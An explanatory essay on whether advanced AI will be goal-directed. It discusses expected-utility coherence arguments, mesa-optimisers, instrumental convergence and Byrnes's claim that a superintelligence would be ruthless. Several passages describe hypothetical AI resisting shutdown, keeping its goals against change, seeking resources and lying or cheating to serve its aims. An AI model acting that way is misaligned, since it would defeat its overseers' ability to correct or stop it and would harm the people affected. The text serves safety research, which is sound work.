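# Which goal-directed architectures are the most likely routes to advanced AI

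## What a goal-directed system is and what the question asks

A goal-directed architecture is a design for an AI system that chooses actions based on their predicted outcomes. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including research. Forecasters disagree about whether it will have a goal-directed architecture and, if so, which one. A route to advanced AI is a kind of system that might become advanced AI, together with the way of building it. The route matters for safety because much of the classic reasoning about dangerous AI assumes a system that has a goal and is good at reaching it. That reasoning may need changes, or may fail, for a system that imitates what a person would have typed or for a collection of narrow tools.

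### Beliefs, goals and choices

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent, very roughly, as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A thermostat, by contrast, switches the heater on below 19 degrees even if someone has unplugged it. A goal-directed controller would predict that switching on an unplugged heater won't warm the room, and would try something else, such as closing a window. Psychologists similarly distinguish habits, which people carry out automatically whatever the results are currently worth, from goal-directed behaviour, in which people select actions by their outcomes.

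The AI industry uses "agent" more loosely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word for a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts a list of four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. A system could have all four and still pursue its goals weakly, or drop them when the context changes. So the spread of products called "agents" doesn't settle what kind of system advanced AI will be.

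The usual way to make the stricter idea exact is a utility function, a rule U that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Beliefs come in as probabilities. The expected utility of an action a is the average score of its possible outcomes o, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

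An expected-utility maximiser acts as if it computed this sum for every available action and took the action with the highest total.

Suppose a coding agent can repair a program by patching the faulty line or rewriting the whole module. It scores a clean, working program at 1, a working but patched program at 0.6 and a broken program at 0. It believes that a patch works nine times in ten, so patching has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54. It believes that a rewrite works six times in ten, so rewriting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, and the agent rewrites. If it learned that rewrites succeed only half the time, the expected utility of rewriting would fall to 0.50 and it would patch. It would also patch, with its original beliefs, if it scored a broken program at −1, because the expected utilities would then be 0.44 for the patch and 0.20 for the rewrite.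 An observer who saw only the agent's choice couldn't tell whether its beliefs or its goal had changed.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) applies the same sum to a coding agent, but scores whole policies (rules for what to do as each new piece of information arrives) instead of single actions, and replaces U with a reward function that developers might derive from human ratings. The paper calls this function a "proxy reward" because the number the agent maximises may differ from what people value.

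Expected-utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, as Tarsney notes, so it does not restrict what an agent can want. But it is a substantive assumption about how an agent pursues its ends. Philosophers dispute the coherence arguments, which hold that an agent must act as an expected-utility maximiser or be open to a sure loss.

### Why goal-directedness comes in degrees

Most systems that do anything interesting fit the description to some degree, but few fit it perfectly. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this fit in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They build a model of how a system would behave if it pursued a given goal with some level of competence, choose the level that best matches the observed behaviour, and compare the model's predictions with random guessing. A system counts as more goal-directed the more the goal helps to predict its behaviour.

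MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal chances, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based model gives that move an 80% probability and has an average score of −0.50 (the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so 0 is perfect). A model that gives each direction a 50% probability scores −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its moves just as well. The researchers point this out and suggest adding a minus sign in such cases if this result is unwanted.

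A low value on a score like this could come from weak pursuit of the goal or from incompetence. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has. They divide the model's improvement over random choices by the improvement it would achieve if it fully used its abilities. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each measurement of a block's height is noisy, but the model can measure as often as it likes. Suppose random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm, and the model achieves 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

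Everitt and colleagues found the middle number by testing each subtask alone. Models that could estimate a block's height well when that was the whole job often took too few measurements when it was one step in a larger job. Most models scored below 1, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The team ran these tests in March and April 2025 on models that developers have since replaced several times, so the scores are no guide to current systems, but the distinction between having an ability and using it for a goal is still useful.

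A system that pursues a goal inconsistently can also be drawn to something the goal doesn't require. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small grid worlds to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in 100% of runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. The researchers could also decode a coarse map of the grid and parts of a multi-step plan from inside the network, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with both. So the model represents its goal and mostly acts on it, but it also tends to move towards keys in a way its task does not explain.

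*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that there is no fact about how goal-directed a system is, and that the term only describes how well a formal model fits the system. This view goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system counts as an agent when treating it as one predicts what it does. By contrast, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, hold that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from behaviour alone. They define an optimiser as a system that searches among options for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. For forecasting, the predictive view is enough as long as the system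 stays in familiar conditions. Structure becomes important when conditions change, because two systems that have behaved the same way so far can then behave quite differently.

### Three meanings of "the AI maximises"

The claim that an AI maximises its reward can be about an algorithm, a training process or a trained network, and many arguments about advanced AI switch between these meanings.

An engineer can write an algorithm that maximises an objective stated in its code. A route planner, for example, compares possible routes and returns the shortest. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that its inventor defined as an explicit maximiser of reward.

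A training process maximises a score in a different sense. It repeatedly adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network in whatever direction improves the score. This is a search over possible networks, and the resulting network need not search for anything itself. An image classifier, for example, is produced by heavy optimisation but only maps pictures to labels.

The trained network may also pursue a goal of its own, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the one that leads to an outcome it is seeking. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and stress that its goal can differ from the score used to train it. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent trying to reach doors and one trying to reach red things would earn the same scores throughout training. In a maze with blue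 doors and red objects, the trained agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects. They also give the example of evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, although many humans decide not to have children.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so a robot that earns reward for putting trash away will probably learn to put trash away, and needn't learn to pursue reward itself. Selecting systems for a property doesn't guarantee that they will pursue it, so nobody can infer a network's goal from its training score. The argument doesn't show what trained networks do pursue, and Turner allows that some may end up seeking reward.

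### How developers build language-model agents

Most of today's AI agents start with pretraining. Developers train a network on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Since people wrote most of the text, the network learns to produce what a person might have written, which is a form of imitation learning. Reinforcement learning comes next: the network attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, distinguishes imitation, which fits demonstrated actions, from reinforcement learning, which optimises outcomes. The scoring can be as simple as in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), where an attempt earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and training raises the expected reward. Developers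 then connect the network to a memory and to tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model drafts a plan, the surrounding software executes it, and feedback from the environment leads to revisions.

Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes, and several of the later disagreements depend on the answer. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international report, says that improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, claims in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that language models get their capabilities almost entirely from pretraining. Both claims can be true if the recent gains are small compared with the capabilities that pretraining supplies. But if the gains keep accumulating, models will be shaped less by imitating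 people and more by getting results.

### Goals, intelligence and shared means

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that greater intelligence need not bring better goals. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a highly intelligent agent could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. He grants some exceptions: a very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an agent with a strong desire to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers only which combinations are possible, not how likely they are, so a forecaster can't use it to predict which goals a particular training method will produce.

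Bostrom's companion claim, instrumental convergence, is that most final goals give a capable agent reason to seek the same means. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, since a robot with a different goal would fetch less coffee, and to acquire resources. Tarsney tests the claim for power in general. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing a utility function at random, with no bias towards any outcome, and asks whether most such agents would do better by seeking power. He finds some truth in the claim, but also many situations in which no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options unless we know its goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. These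 arguments assume that the agent is instrumentally rational. A system that pursues its goal only occasionally has the same reasons to seek power but acts on them less reliably, so the degree of goal-directedness matters a great deal.

### Three readings of "most likely route"

"Most likely route" might mean the kind of system that people build first, the kind that becomes most capable, or the kind that most affects what happens. These could be three different kinds of system. Suppose a language-model agent is the first system to match skilled people across most intellectual work. Four years later, one laboratory has a planner that learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. It beats the language-model agents at everything, but it is so expensive that the laboratory uses it only to design chips. Meanwhile, millions of cheap specialised services cause most of the change in the economy.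 In this case, the language-model agent came first, the planner is the most capable, and the services have the largest effect.

This distinction matters when interpreting forecasts. Byrnes expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to come from a new paradigm and not from modified language models. Someone could accept that forecast and still expect language models to reach the level of skilled people first. The readings also require different evidence. Current investment and recent progress are good evidence of what comes first, but much weaker evidence of which design has the highest ceiling. Effects depend on the number of systems and on how much damage or good each can do, so a kind that is unlikely to be built could still matter a great deal. Some people fear this of a runaway optimiser, which would keep gaining capability and resources until nobody could stop it.

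Five views of the route recur in the debate:

- Advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser, with one fixed scoring of outcomes behind all its choices.
- It will be a planner or reinforcement learner with one objective, like the "brain-like" system that *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes, which learns from reward and plans with a model of the world.
- It will be a set of tools and services with bounded tasks, and no single agent will need to pursue a goal across all of them.
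- It will grow out of predictors of human behaviour, the kind of system that Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider when they discuss a sufficiently advanced algorithm trained to imitate humans.
- It will be a trained agent with many context-dependent drives, learned tendencies that each influence behaviour only in some situations.

The expected-utility view describes how a system behaves, while the other four mainly describe what it consists of or how people build it. A planner, or even a collection of services taken as a whole, might therefore also fit the expected-utility view.

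## The view that advanced AI will maximise expected utility

The expected-utility view is attractive because the main argument for it, unlike those for the other four views, doesn't depend on the system's design. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, made this argument in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, developed it. They argued that an agent with conflicting preferences will sometimes throw away things it values. A highly capable agent wouldn't do that, they said, so its preferences must be consistent, and an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximises expected utility. If they are right, people can know something important about advanced AI before they know whether it will be a language model, a planner or something nobody has thought of yet.

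The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, separates the steps of the argument so that he can test each one:

1. If an agent does not act as if it maximises expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that will leave it with a guaranteed loss.
2. Advanced AI will not accept such a series of trades.
3. So advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.

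Bales adds that the conclusion is useful only if it helps people predict what an AI will do. An AI that behaves "as if" it maximises expected utility may or may not calculate expected utility internally.

Yudkowsky's own version is more cautious. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) quotes a summary in which Yudkowsky claims that strong optimisation removes the inconsistencies that people could easily compute. People therefore shouldn't expect to predict a particular inconsistency in a very capable agent, though it may have subtler ones they can't find.

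### The four axioms and the money pumps

The link between consistent preferences and expected utility is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability. They proved that some utility function represents an agent's preferences, with the agent always favouring the lottery of higher expected utility, if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms:

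- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z).
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to a certain Y when the chance of X is high enough, and prefers the certain Y when that chance is low enough.

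The theorem is not about losses or exploitation, so a defender of step 1 has to show separately, for each axiom, that an agent who violates it is open to a sure loss. Philosophers call this a money-pump argument. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) requires that the agent end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which decisions it would face. If the agent didn't know, the loss might only show that it was badly informed.

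The simplest money pump works against cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A. It pays a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again and is 3 dollars poorer. No utility function fits these preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A.

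A violation of independence can be just as expensive. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo, but prefers a coin flip between Oslo and staying at home to a coin flip between Rome and staying at home. It starts with a ticket that wins the Rome holiday on heads and nothing on tails. It pays a dollar to swap this for a ticket that wins the Oslo holiday on heads instead. If the coin lands heads, it prefers Rome to Oslo, so it pays another dollar to swap back. It then has the holiday its first ticket would have given it, but is 2 dollars poorer. If the coin lands tails, it stays at home, as it would have anyway, and is 1 dollar poorer.

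Bales points out that nobody has found a pump of this kind for continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of some disaster, whether the chance is 10%, 1% or far smaller. This looks odd, but the agent gets something for its penny, so the loss isn't guaranteed. It also isn't obvious that a capable AI would avoid such a preference. Bales imagines a system that counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed price to reduce any chance of it.

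So step 1 is currently unsupported. The gap in the argument for continuity is a fairly minor problem, because theorists can assume continuity to keep the model simple or use an existing model that doesn't require it. Completeness has been a bigger problem.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for step 1 and found that none establishes it. Several, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, only connect axioms to utility functions. The "Dutch book" arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that are sometimes worse than an alternative and never better, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the avoidance of losses alone, but Thornley finds that the derivation overlooks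 completeness and continuity.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that translating mathematics into English always leaves out some assumptions. He offered his own small theorem, that an agent cannot have cyclic preferences if it names a price for every swap and cannot be money-pumped. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that an agent can avoid cycles without maximising expected utility. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and agreeing that the completeness axiom is open to doubt.

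### Preferences with gaps

Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to either option would make her prefer it, as it would in a choice between two pots of ten dollars. But she might still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. A utility function can't represent this gap, because the album would need the same score as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, even though she prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that such preferences are common in everyday life, although the standard theory treats them as irrational.

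An agent with this gap can lose money. It can swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Its preferences allow these swaps but don't require them, whereas the agent with the A, B, C cycle has preferences that require its swaps. Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar keeps the album when someone offers the egg alone. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

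Thornley proves that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A so that it can choose between B and C later. If B is worse than A, the rule excludes B and leaves C. This conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, and an agent that saw this coming would have kept A. An agent that follows the rule can therefore have incomplete preferences and still avoid every money pump that exploits them. The result also matters for Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity, which all assume completeness.

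Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds after all for his purposes, because he wants to model how an AI behaves, while Thornley is interested in how it decides. An observer who sees the agent refuse to swap the album for the egg could record a preference for the album, since in this case a memory of past choices and a complete set of preferences lead to the same behaviour.

### Committees and contracts

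In his essay *Why Subagents?*, published four years before *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth also concluded that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable. He compared such an agent to a committee in which each member has an ordinary utility function and a veto, so the committee makes a trade only if every member approves. No series of trades can return the committee to its starting point at a loss, yet no single utility function describes its preferences. One of his examples was a financial market with many traders.

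Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a committee like this has a reason to turn itself into a utility maximiser. They imagine two people, John and David, who must share a pizza and who score the toppings as follows:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

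Someone occasionally offers John and David a different pizza in exchange for the one they have. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so their vetoes together block a change they both want.

They can do better by signing a contract in advance. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. To make the contract fair, they may need to leave part of it to chance. Suppose that, over a hundred evenings, John's concession would let through 20 swaps and David's would let through 40. They agree that John's concession always applies and that a coin flip at the signing decides whether David's does. On average, 20 evenings then move from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. The net effect is that 20 mushroom evenings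 become pepperoni evenings, and John and David each gain 20 points.

After the signing, the pair acts like a utility maximiser whichever way the coin lands. If David gives up his veto, they have a full ranking of the toppings. If he keeps it, they still can't rank anchovy against pepperoni, but they now prefer both to mushroom, so a utility function can give anchovy and pepperoni the same score. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind can close any gap in preferences that blocks an improvement, and that a utility function can represent gaps that block nothing as ties.

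They acknowledge that it is odd for John and David to look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They also acknowledge that the two must agree about which offers are likely to come, that negotiation has costs, and that people with private information sometimes fail to strike a deal that would benefit both. Thornley's deeper objection is that the committee loses out because it follows a short-sighted rule, turning down any swap that a member dislikes at that moment. An agent that plans ahead would notice that it can go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, and it could make both swaps without deciding whether it prefers anchovy to either of the others. It would get the benefit of the contract while keeping the gaps in its preferences.

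Thornley seems to be right that incomplete preferences need not leave a far-sighted agent worse off, but the gaps in an agent's preferences may not last. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, or a process such as evolution or machine-learning training, might look ahead on behalf of a short-sighted agent and fill its gaps. This matters in practice because Thornley has proposed training agents to have a gap between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. Small changes to either option would then give them no reason to resist or seek a shutdown. The plan fails if capable agents tend to complete their preferences.

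### Independence and agents that rewrite themselves

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the mathematics of agency, objects to the independence axiom. In the holiday example, the agent pays its second dollar because, once it has seen heads, it stops caring about what would have happened on tails. Garrabrant denies that an ideal agent has to do this. An "updateless" agent keeps to the policy that looked best before the flip, whatever it then observes. It preferred the flip between Oslo and home, so it pays one dollar for that ticket, gets Oslo on heads, and doesn't switch back. Although it violates independence, it gets the gamble it wanted and never pays the second dollar.

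Agents sometimes benefit from being updateless. Suppose a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 50 dollars. On heads, it gives the agent a million dollars only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has already seen tails gains nothing by paying. Before the flip, however, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 50 = 499,975 dollars, while refusing has an expected value of zero. An ordinary agent that expected to meet this predictor and could rewrite itself would therefore turn itself into one that pays.

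Garrabrant holds that a rational agent may have a utility function but doesn't need one. He accepts the usual description of updateless agents as choosing the policy with the highest expected utility, but says they could use any complete ranking of lotteries equally well to choose a policy. He doubts that learned systems will be updateless by the time people lose control of them, though he finds this more plausible for systems that can inspect and modify themselves.

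Self-modification also supports a more modest defence of the utility maximiser. A utility maximiser has the same reason to keep its utility function as the coffee-fetching robot has to keep its goal. Among the kinds of agent that theorists can describe exactly, it is the least obviously unstable when it can rewrite itself, so it is a reasonable starting point for thinking about what such a system might become. The predictor example shows that even this agent would change how it responds to new observations, though it would still maximise expected utility as judged from the earlier point.

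This defence makes it plausible that a utility maximiser would remain one, but it doesn't establish that other agents would become one. Bales gives a reason to doubt that they would. Suppose the earlier agent, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, is designing its successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to give up one of these preferences, so it builds one that prefers A to C. That successor will spend money to get A instead of C, which the original agent considers a worse outcome. So an inconsistent agent may have a reason to build an inconsistent successor.

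### Whether capable systems would avoid exploitation

The case for step 2 is that developers work hard to make their systems competent, markets and users select the competent ones, and AI systems increasingly help with the work. Exploitability makes systems less competent, so these pressures should remove it. Bales accepts that they tend to reduce exploitability but doubts that they will eliminate it.

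Company boards face strong competitive pressure, and many decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The board has the same cyclic preferences as the agent that lost 3 dollars, yet companies continue to vote this way. Either hardly anyone manages to exploit the cycles, or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals satisfy the axioms more closely than people do, perhaps because simpler preferences are easier to keep consistent.

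He then weighs the benefits of full consistency against its drawbacks. A flaw in an agent's preferences does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. Such a person usually has easier ways to take advantage of the agent. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from better information, and states threaten force. These methods also work against a perfect utility maximiser.

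On the other side, an agent could instead put the effort of making its preferences consistent into something else, such as understanding financial markets better. The computation is also demanding, because even 50 yes-or-no facts about the world have about a quadrillion possible combinations, each of which can matter to an expected utility. An agent that only behaves as if it maximises expected utility faces the same difficulty, since it must somehow have solved the same problem to always choose as a perfect maximiser would. It could use a coarser description of the world or settle for approximate answers, but then it only approximates expected-utility maximisation. Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity probably outweigh the benefits, and that step 2 is therefore false as stated.

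### What the conclusion would tell a forecaster

Even a sound argument might have an empty conclusion. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take any agent, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

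An agent gets the highest possible score at every step under a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. It maximises the utility function that rewards those twitches, but it isn't trying to achieve anything, and nobody would expect it to gather resources or resist being switched off.

This trick even applies to the agent with the money pump, which paid 3 dollars to go from A to C to B and back to A, because it may have wanted the round trip. Ngo discusses an agent that pays 50 dollars to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 more to go on to Berkeley and 50 more to return to San Francisco. The agent has wasted 150 dollars if it cares only about which city it is in, but it may have spent the money well if it cares about the whole course of events.

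A defender could insist that utility functions apply only to states of the world at a single moment, but Ngo argues that this would exclude sensible goals. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and nobody could tell from the state of the world at the end whether that had happened. The restriction also fails to make the traveller's journey inconsistent, because the traveller is older and has new memories, so it never returns to exactly the same state. To call the journey inconsistent, an observer has to decide which differences between states count, and the axioms don't specify this.

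*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) distinguishes the twitching robot from real agents by counting a system as goal-directed if modelling it as a utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. The easiest way to predict a chess program is usually to ask which move would help it win. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot just as well as one that models the world and scores outcomes, and it is shorter. The measure by MacDermott and colleagues also depends on how well a goal predicts behaviour. Shah replied that passing this test doesn't show that an AI is dangerous, since many of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, yet the laptops pose no risk of taking over the world.

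Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the strongest reply to Shah. She agrees that consistency doesn't logically rule out any behaviour, but argues that for forecasting it is enough that it makes some behaviour more likely. She also argues that consistency depends on what happens inside an agent. She compares two parked cars, one with a couple enjoying a chat and the other with a couple who can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is likely to move once the argument is over.

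In the same way, an agent may behave as if it wanted an odd series of purchases when it has conflicting preferences. Grace imagines an assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for 7 dollars, then saves a dollar by switching to an evenings-only deal. It now pays 6 dollars for evening access, more than the price of the ordinary membership it first chose. If the assistant cares about the user's money, both it and its developer have a reason to fix this, and a competitor without the problem would have an advantage. Grace expects such changes to produce a less conflicted version of the same agent, which would waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively. An agent that valued a red ball at anything between 10 and 15 blue ones might settle on 12, and is very unlikely to start twitching instead.

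She doesn't claim to know how strong this force is, and notes that people have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary Grace wrote for her research organisation, lists four conditions for an agent to correct itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely losses must be large enough to deserve attention, the agent must see those losses as a reason to become consistent, and it must be able to change its own preferences.

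Shah largely agreed with Grace once they had compared positions. He had been arguing that a system's intelligence doesn't imply that it has goals, and her argument begins with a system that already has some. He said that consistency may explain how weak goals become stronger, but something else has to explain why the system has goals at all. He doubted, for example, that GPT-3, the best-known language model at the time, cared about anything. Omohundro's original argument also begins with a system that has goals, because he defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish.

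Ngo was less satisfied. Grace relies on preferences inside the agent, but she explains a preference as a tendency to bring about certain outcomes, which is again a matter of behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games. A designer can prove theorems about health points, and they are related to real health, but a surgeon who tried to build the artificial liver with the most health points would go badly wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant in the discussion, answered that a theory of health points would still greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted that, but he objects to using utility functions to understand how an AI works inside, where he thinks concepts, instincts and desires will be more useful.

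Ngo's argument is stronger on this point, but Grace's main claim still holds. We can see that the gym assistant is wasting money, and that its developer will want to fix it, without a full theory of preferences. Ngo's objection instead undermines the idea that the repaired assistant must contain anything like a single function that scores every possible outcome.

### What survives for trained systems

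Bales rejects the argument but keeps a weaker version, in which pressure to avoid exploitation will push advanced AI towards behaving like a utility maximiser, especially in situations that it meets often and where exploitation is a serious danger. How close it will get is unknown. Predicting an AI's behaviour from this requires further assumptions about which utility functions are likely. For example, an AI that values every game of chess it wins, with no limit on when, where or how many, has a reason to acquire resources and to survive. Bales notes that such predictions come mostly from the added assumption, and that it may be more useful to ask directly which goals an AI will have. He recommends using expected utility as one model among several, together with game theory and looser ideas of goal-directedness.

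Most of the original argument concerns agents that examine and repair their own preferences. Today's systems get their tendencies from training, so the pressure to be consistent comes mainly from outside the system. Suppose a developer trains an AI to buy supplies for factories and scores it on the value of what it buys minus what it spends. If it swaps A for C, C for B and B for A and loses 3 dollars, the loss lowers its score, and training weakens whatever caused the swaps. The AI doesn't have to notice the inconsistency or try to remove it. The argument is therefore stronger in one respect when applied to training, because it avoids the demanding conditions that AI Impacts lists for an agent that corrects itself.

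In other respects it weakens the argument. Training acts only on losses that occur during training. If the AI has cyclic preferences about three rare metals and no training task ever offers all three, nothing corrects the cycle. Bales makes the related point that a trained system is likely to resemble a utility maximiser mostly in environments similar to those it was trained in. Training can also remove a loss without changing the preferences that caused it. The purchasing AI might learn never to buy back something it has just sold, which would stop the 3-dollar loss, much as Thornley's rule protects an agent without filling the gaps in its preferences.

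The developer's score also determines what counts as a loss. Grace gives the example of an AI that pays 15 dollars for a red ball on Tuesdays, although its owner would refuse to pay 13. The AI may be consistent and have a stronger preference for red balls on Tuesdays, but the owner still has a reason to change it. Training therefore pushes the AI towards behaviour that the developer scores highly. As Turner argues about reward, the AI may do well on that score without having it as a goal.

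The argument gives reason to expect that trained systems will waste less and less on the kinds of task that developers train and test them on, and competition between developers makes this more likely. It gives little reason to expect one fixed scoring of outcomes behind everything a system does. A purchasing AI could be impossible to exploit in any market it knows and still have quite different priorities when it writes a report or talks to a customer. Researchers can test whether a model's preferences are consistent across such settings, and the results should count for more than the axioms.

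## The view that advanced AI will be a planner or reinforcement learner with one objective

Steven Byrnes reaches a conclusion close to the expected-utility view, but he argues from what an AI can do rather than from the consistency of its preferences. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that superintelligence will get its abilities from consequentialist search, which means choosing actions by working out which ones would bring about a wanted result. He thinks such a search is ruthless unless someone finds out how to make it otherwise, and he expects every superintelligence to be ruthless. By ruthless, he means the AI would lie, cheat or steal whenever this served its aims, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died.

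### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes begins with feats an AI might perform without human help, such as building a company over many years or inventing a new scientific field. An AI that chose its actions at random would have almost no chance of doing either, so something must explain how a successful AI finds actions that work. Byrnes knows of only two explanations that hold up in practice.

One is consequentialist search, which includes reinforcement learning and model-based planning (choosing actions by simulating their results in a learned model of the world). Researchers designed these algorithms to find whatever actions score highest. According to Byrnes, people who worked with them before language models became dominant will confirm that they are ruthless unless programmers work to prevent it. He doesn't mind this in an AI that plays chess or designs chips.

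The other explanation is imitation, which Byrnes credits with nearly all the abilities of today's language models. Most people aren't ruthless, so an AI that imitates them won't be ruthless by default either.

Byrnes then argues that imitation can't go far beyond what people already know. Humans invented language, science and industry with nobody to copy. He thinks language models as we know them couldn't make similar progress, even if millions of them were sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years.

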